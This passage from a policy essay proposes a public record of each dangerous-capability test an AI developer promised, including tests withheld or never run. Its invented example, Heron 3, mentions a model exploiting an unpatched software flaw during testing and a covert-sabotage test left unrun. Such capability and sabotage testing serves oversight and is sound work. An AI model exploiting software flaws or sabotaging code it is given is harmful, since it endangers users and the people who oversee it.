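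Developers should also report changes between system cards just as carefully. Simula compared Anthropic's card with four earlier ones and found that it no longer included some details on contamination, but few customers will read five system cards to choose a model. With a note of changes like the one in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant, they don't have to.

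## A status record for every evaluation

Anthropic's sentence on chemical tests and Google's on its two omitted research tasks were voluntary. Medical researchers, sustainability reporters and American courts have rules for what to write when something is missing. Each of these rules would need changes to work for AI evaluations, but together they cover most of what a developer would need.

### Conventions from other fields

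Clinical trial researchers usually measure several outcomes and may leave some out of the published report. The ORBIT project (Outcome Reporting Bias in Trials) gave reviewers nine codes for such omissions. Dwan, Gamble and colleagues explained the codes in *Assessing the potential for outcome reporting bias in a review* (2010) and tried them on a review of magnesium as a treatment for asthma. Codes A to D apply if the researchers clearly analysed the outcome but gave an incomplete result or none. E and F apply if they clearly measured it but may not have analysed it. If the report does not mention the outcome, the reviewer uses clinical knowledge to judge whether the researchers probably measured it (G) or probably did not (H). Code I is for outcomes the researchers clearly did not measure.

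Eight trials in the magnesium review gave no result for hospital admission. Two clinicians and two statisticians coded the trials separately, agreed on a code for each, and then asked the researchers what had happened. They could confirm only one of their eight judgements. In three trials every patient was already in hospital, so the outcome did not apply, but the reports had not made this clear. In two others the researchers had not measured admission. One team did not reply, and another's answer did not settle the question. For lung function, the reviewers were right about three trials out of four.

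*Outcome reporting bias in trials* describes the codes as highly sensitive even when reviewers have only the published report. A sensitive method catches most real cases of bias, but it can still raise many false alarms. The trial researchers could have prevented each error on hospital admission with one sentence.

AI developers could adopt ORBIT's distinction between tests that someone ran and tests that nobody ran, and outside reviewers could adopt its practice of labelling guesses as guesses. But ORBIT's main codes are designed to catch researchers who hide a treatment's failure to work, whereas the result a developer would want to hide in a test for dangerous abilities is the model's success. ORBIT's separate codes for harmful side effects are a closer match. According to *Assessment of outcome reporting bias in studies included in Campbell systematic reviews*, they indicate a high risk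 of bias when researchers present or suppress data in a way that masks a treatment's harms.

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which writes standards for companies' sustainability reports, requires companies to explain each gap. GRI (2021) accepts four reasons for omitting a required item: it does not apply, the law forbids reporting it, it is confidential, or the information is unavailable or incomplete. A company that cites a legal prohibition must describe it. If information is unavailable, the company must explain why, what it is doing to get the information, and how long that should take. The company puts all of this in an index. For example, the *Global Reporting Initiative Content Index* of Clariant, a chemicals company, has columns for the omitted requirement and the reason.

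GRI allows no omissions for seven basic items, including the reporting period, corrections to earlier reports, and the list of topics the company considers most significant. For an AI developer, the equivalents would be the model version and the list of expected tests.

GRI also had to distinguish items that do not apply to a company from items the company lacks. In one draft, GRI told companies to enter "not applicable" if they lacked an item such as a required policy. Under the final standard, such a company reports that it has no policy. "Not applicable" is for cases such as a foundation with no shareholders being asked about controlling shareholders. Likewise, an AI developer that did not run a relevant test should report that it did not run it, rather than marking it "not applicable".

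GRI's "information unavailable" would be a bad reason to copy, because it covers both data that a company has not collected and data that is not good enough to report. A developer could use it for a test it never ran, or for a test with an alarming result that it blames on poor data.

American freedom of information law has a stricter convention. LLRX's *FOIA Facts* (2003) explains that the Freedom of Information Act originally had no procedure for telling requesters what an agency was withholding. In 1973, a federal appeals court ruled in *Vaughn v. Rosen* that agencies must itemise what they withhold. The resulting list is called a *Vaughn index*. According to *Vaughn Indices*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, it must identify each withheld document, name the legal exemption, and explain how disclosure would damage the interest the exemption protects. A judge can then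 rule on the withholding without reading the document.

Most AI disclosures do not explain what damage releasing the withheld material would cause. Anthropic labelled one of its redactions "public safety reasons", which identifies an interest but not how releasing the passage would harm it. But a Vaughn index does not help with unperformed evaluations, because an agency can list only documents that exist. In a 2012 case cited in the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, a court held that the CIA did not have to search for records that the plaintiffs speculated it should have created. Requesters also have no right to an index until they go to court.

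The European Medicines Agency publishes clinical reports that drug companies submit for approval, without waiting for a lawsuit. A company that wants to redact passages as commercially confidential must justify the redactions to the agency, which can refuse. A similar procedure would catch many unnecessary redactions in system cards, but only if a regulator already had the full text. The EU AI Office should have it, but California's officials do not. The procedure would also not reveal a test that nobody ran, because it covers only documents that a company has submitted.

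### Evaluation Cards and the blank field

The closest equivalent in AI is the framework and website that *Evaluation Cards* presented in June 2026. The framework is based on 52 papers, and the website was refined through interviews with 12 practitioners. The site brings together published results from leaderboards, evaluation software and contributors, and by 4 June it had 101,955 results for 5,816 models.

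The framework includes an item on the "file drawer", the traditional name for completed but unpublished studies. The item covers what legal, procedural or strategic constraints limited publication, and how the evaluators address the risk of selective reporting or unreported evaluations. This is the right information to request, but the website has no field for it. Its designers included only items likely to appear in published documents, because evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand. The site also starts from published results, so a test that a developer ran and kept entirely private has no entry that could show a gap.

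An optional field for unreported evaluations would not solve the problem. The designers call their standard "permissive", and evaluators do not have to complete all 28 fields. The site shows which fields are blank and calculates a completeness score, but it does not distinguish a field left blank on purpose from one for which nobody had recorded the information. Another field, on whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, disappears from the page if left blank.

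A blank under "unreported evaluations" could mean that the developer had none, that it had some and chose not to mention them, or that the employee filling in the form did not know. As with silence about test scores, a blank is informative only if most developers with something to report fill in the field. The site already has a field for a link to a *preregistration*, a plan that evaluators publish before they run a test. Only 0.0% of benchmarks had such a link, so readers cannot infer anything about a particular evaluator from a blank there.

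The field must therefore be compulsory and allow "none" as an answer, because "none", unlike a blank, is a claim that someone could later disprove.

### The contents of the record

The record below combines these conventions with the better practices among AI developers and their reviewers. It is not an existing standard. The developer would complete it for every expected test and publish it with the system card.

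| Entry | What the developer writes | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected test | The name of the test, and where and when the developer promised it | Trial registries |
| Model version | The exact version tested, and any difference from the released one | Evaluation Cards |
| Status | Reported, partly withheld, result withheld or not run | ORBIT codes |
| Layer withheld | The method, questions, score or conclusion | Vaughn index |
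| Reason | The reason, with a fact that someone could check | GRI's required explanations |
| Decision-maker | The person or body that decided to withhold or skip the test | None of the four conventions |
| Reviewer and access | Who checked the entry, what they saw and whether they agree | The European Medicines Agency's checks and METR's reviews |
| Effect on the risk conclusion | What the developer concludes or assumes without a public result | STREAM's criteria on conclusions |
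| Date for reconsideration | When the developer will publish the result, run the test or review the decision | GRI's time frame |

The record should name the decision-maker because the same gap can have very different implications depending on who caused it. For example, an entry naming who kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute could have prevented weeks of speculation.

The effect on the risk conclusion is probably the most useful entry for someone deciding whether to use the model. A developer without a result can act as though the model had failed, rely on other named evidence, or admit that its conclusion does not cover this risk. Without this entry, readers may take "overall risk is low" to cover dangers the developer never examined.

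### Why the list of tests comes first

A complete record is of little use if the developer can choose which evaluations to list after seeing the results. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of crossing the danger threshold on each of five independent tests. If the developer fixes the list beforehand, the chance that all five results are reassuring is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If it can drop the tests that went badly, it can publish a wholly reassuring record unless the model crosses all five thresholds, so the chance rises to 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 99.8%.

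A fixed list also protects researchers who have a good reason for a gap. *Selective outcome reporting in randomised controlled trials including participants with stroke* applied the ORBIT codes to 123 trials. In one trial, the researchers had named a main outcome in a public registry but did not report it, explaining that a substantial proportion of the participants had been unable to take the test. The reviewers could see from the registry that the outcome was missing, and because of the explanation they gave the trial code I, which carries no suspicion of bias.

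An AI developer should set its list of tests before anyone runs them on any checkpoint of the new model, because an early checkpoint's score is a good guide to the final model's score. The list should include every test that the developer promised in its framework, that the law requires, or that the developer reported for the previous model. To retire a test, the developer should keep it on the list for one more release and give the reason. The developer can add a test later if it records the date and does so before running the test.

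Sometimes the list itself is sensitive. *Evaluation Cards* mentions publishing a *cryptographic hash* of the private plan instead. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Outsiders cannot recover the list from the hash, but a reviewer who later receives the list can recalculate the hash and confirm that the list has not been altered. The developer should add some random text to the file before hashing it, since an outsider could otherwise try likely lists until one matched.

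### An invented model with five tests

A hypothetical developer, Alder, releases a model called Heron 3 on 1 March 2027. On 4 January, before any testing, Alder published a list of five expected tests. It had promised four of them in its framework, and its agreement with a government agency provided for the nuclear test.

| Entry | Virology questions | Nuclear weapons knowledge | Network attack | AI research tasks | Covert sabotage |
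|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised in | Framework | Agreement with the agency | Framework | Framework | Framework |
| Model version | Released version | Released version | Released version | Heron 2 only | None |
| Status | Reported: 31% correct, threshold 45% | Result withheld | Result withheld | Not run on Heron 3 | Not run |
| Layer withheld | None | Questions, method and score | The attack and the score | None | None |
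| Reason | None needed | The agency has classified the material | The model used an unpatched flaw in commercial software, which Alder reported to the supplier on 12 February | Heron 2 completed 3 of 20 tasks, threshold 10, and Heron 3 did no better on two shorter tests | Building the test took five weeks longer than planned |
| Decision-maker | Head of evaluations | The agency | Head of security | Head of evaluations | Chief executive |
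| Reviewer and access | A university biologist, who read every answer | Two cleared scientists, who saw the full result and agree with the conclusion | A nonprofit, which saw the full result, accepts hiding the attack and objects to hiding the score | None | None |
| Effect on the risk conclusion | Supports "low" | Alder's conclusion of "low" relies on it | Alder applies the safeguards for a model above the threshold | Alder assumes the same risk as for Heron 2 | Alder draws no conclusion, and bars unsupervised use on its own code |
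| Date for reconsideration | Next model | 1 March 2028 | When the fix is out, or 12 June 2027 | After any further training, or 1 September 2027 | Test due on 29 March 2027 |

Alder could instead have published a card with two sentences: "Heron 3 answered 31% of virology questions correctly, below our threshold of 45%. We judge its biological risk to be low." Both sentences would be true, but readers would not know that Alder had planned four other tests. Even a reader who learned the names of those tests would not know which of them Alder had run, and there would be 16 possible combinations.

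A software company that wants Heron 3 to edit its code overnight cares most about sabotage. It can see from the record that Alder does not yet trust the model to do this unsupervised, and can wait for the test on 29 March. If it had only the two-sentence card, it might start using the model on the day of the release. A rival researcher could use the record to question whether two short tests are enough to show that Heron 3 is no better than Heron 2 at AI research, since no reviewer has checked that entry.

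The record also shows that hiding the score was a poor decision. As the nonprofit points out, an unpatched flaw is a good reason to hide the attack but not the score. Hiding the score also achieves little, because Alder has applied the safeguards for a model above the threshold, so readers will suspect that the score was high. The nuclear entry is the hardest to check, because readers have to trust the agency and two scientists. They at least know that the test took place and that Alder's conclusion depends on it.

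### Objections to publishing the record

Alder's record makes it look less careful than a rival that published only a good virology score. The company's security staff might add that the record helps attackers, since the network entry reveals that Heron 3 can exploit a flaw in some commercial product. This is a serious problem if readers can guess the product, and a worse one if anyone can download the model, because Alder could not then stop people from repeating the attack. In such cases Alder should describe the test more vaguely or delay the entry until the fix is out. An entry about an untested safeguard also calls for some caution, since it suggests where an attacker might try first. The entry saying that Alder was late in building a sabotage test does not help attackers.

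The extra work is a fair concern for developers with many small releases. The nine Chinese companies that SemiAnalysis reviewed released 857 models, or about 95 each. At five tests per model and nine entries per test, each company would have had to complete more than 4,000 entries. Few would do this properly, and *Evaluation Cards* describes poor take-up of earlier forms, which suggests that many would not do it at all. Minor versions could share the main model's record and list only the differences. A reported test needs little more than a page reference. The format matters less than the content. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepts other documents in place of a Vaughn index if they serve the same purpose, and in one case the Department of Justice relied on seven affidavits. For a flagship model, the developer should already know everything in the record, including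 who decided to skip a sabotage test.

Lawyers will object to publishing "we ran out of time" because a victim's lawyer would quote it in court after an accident. In an American lawsuit, though, the victim could usually demand the company's internal records anyway, and a published entry would at least show that Alder had considered the risk and restricted the model. A developer that stays silent also takes a legal risk if it claims to have followed its framework, because California bans large developers from making materially misleading statements about that. The objection is strongest where the law is unclear and outsiders have little access to company records, since an honest developer there may create evidence against itself that a silent one avoids. Legislators could reduce this disadvantage by barring courts from treating an accurate entry as an admission of fault, while leaving the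 developer liable for the failure to test. American courts already apply a similar rule to repairs, under which a victim generally cannot use the fact that a company fixed a hazard after an accident to prove that it had been negligent.

Companies may also fill the record with stock phrases. The history of the Vaughn index suggests that they will unless someone can reject bad entries, and system cards have no judge to do that. In 2012 a judge ordered the Federal Communications Commission to redo an index because it relied on "conclusory assertions", according to a case summary in the Department of Justice's *Vaughn Index*. Judges can insist on detail because the agency has to justify each withholding, but even they give substantial weight to its predictions of harm to national security, according to the department's guide.

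Requiring a checkable fact with each reason would help, because a developer can always cite "security", but "we reported the flaw to the supplier on 12 February" is false if Alder did not report it. Readers can also count how often a developer gives the same reason. GRI warns that frequent appeals to confidentiality or unavailable information reduce a report's credibility. A developer that runs out of time for the same test on three models in a row deserves the same suspicion. A company could still fill in all 45 entries for five badly designed tests. *Evaluation Cards* calls a related danger "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete documentation as evidence of good testing.

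The most worrying objection is that the record may discourage testing, since developers gain less from a test if they cannot hide bad scores. This is a real danger for optional tests, but a smaller one for promised tests, because the record would show that the developer broke its promise. Developers can also give themselves a reason to test by treating a model with a missing result as if it had failed. Alder, for example, cannot use Heron 3 unsupervised on Alder's own code until it runs the sabotage test.

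A developer might respond by listing fewer or easier tests. If it listed only two easy ones, it could publish a perfect record every time. Keeping retired tests on the list for one more release makes their removal visible but does not prevent it. For the gravest risks, a regulator or standards body would have to set a minimum list of tests.

### When only a regulator should see an entry

Publishing an entry for some tests would be dangerous, because it would point to an unfamiliar threat or to an unpatched flaw in a model that anyone can download. A government may also have classified the fact that it tested a model. In these cases the developer should give the full entry to a regulator and publish only a count, such as "this record omits two entries, which the AI Office has seen". If even the count would reveal too much, the developer can publish a range or release the count later.

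A regulator-only entry is better than a public one only if the regulator has staff who understand the test, the power to ask for the result, and the power to order publication if the developer's reason is poor. The EU AI Office comes closest to meeting these conditions, since it should receive nearly unredacted reports. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be a worse choice. White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, so a record that only the center saw could stay secret for political reasons long after the security reason had gone.

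Embarrassment, extra work and fear of lawsuits do not justify making an entry private. If publishing one entry would be dangerous, the others should still be public. Alder might have to keep its network attack entry private until the supplier fixes the flaw, but its customers could still read about the sabotage test. Each private entry also needs a date on which the regulator will publish it or explain publicly why it is still secret.
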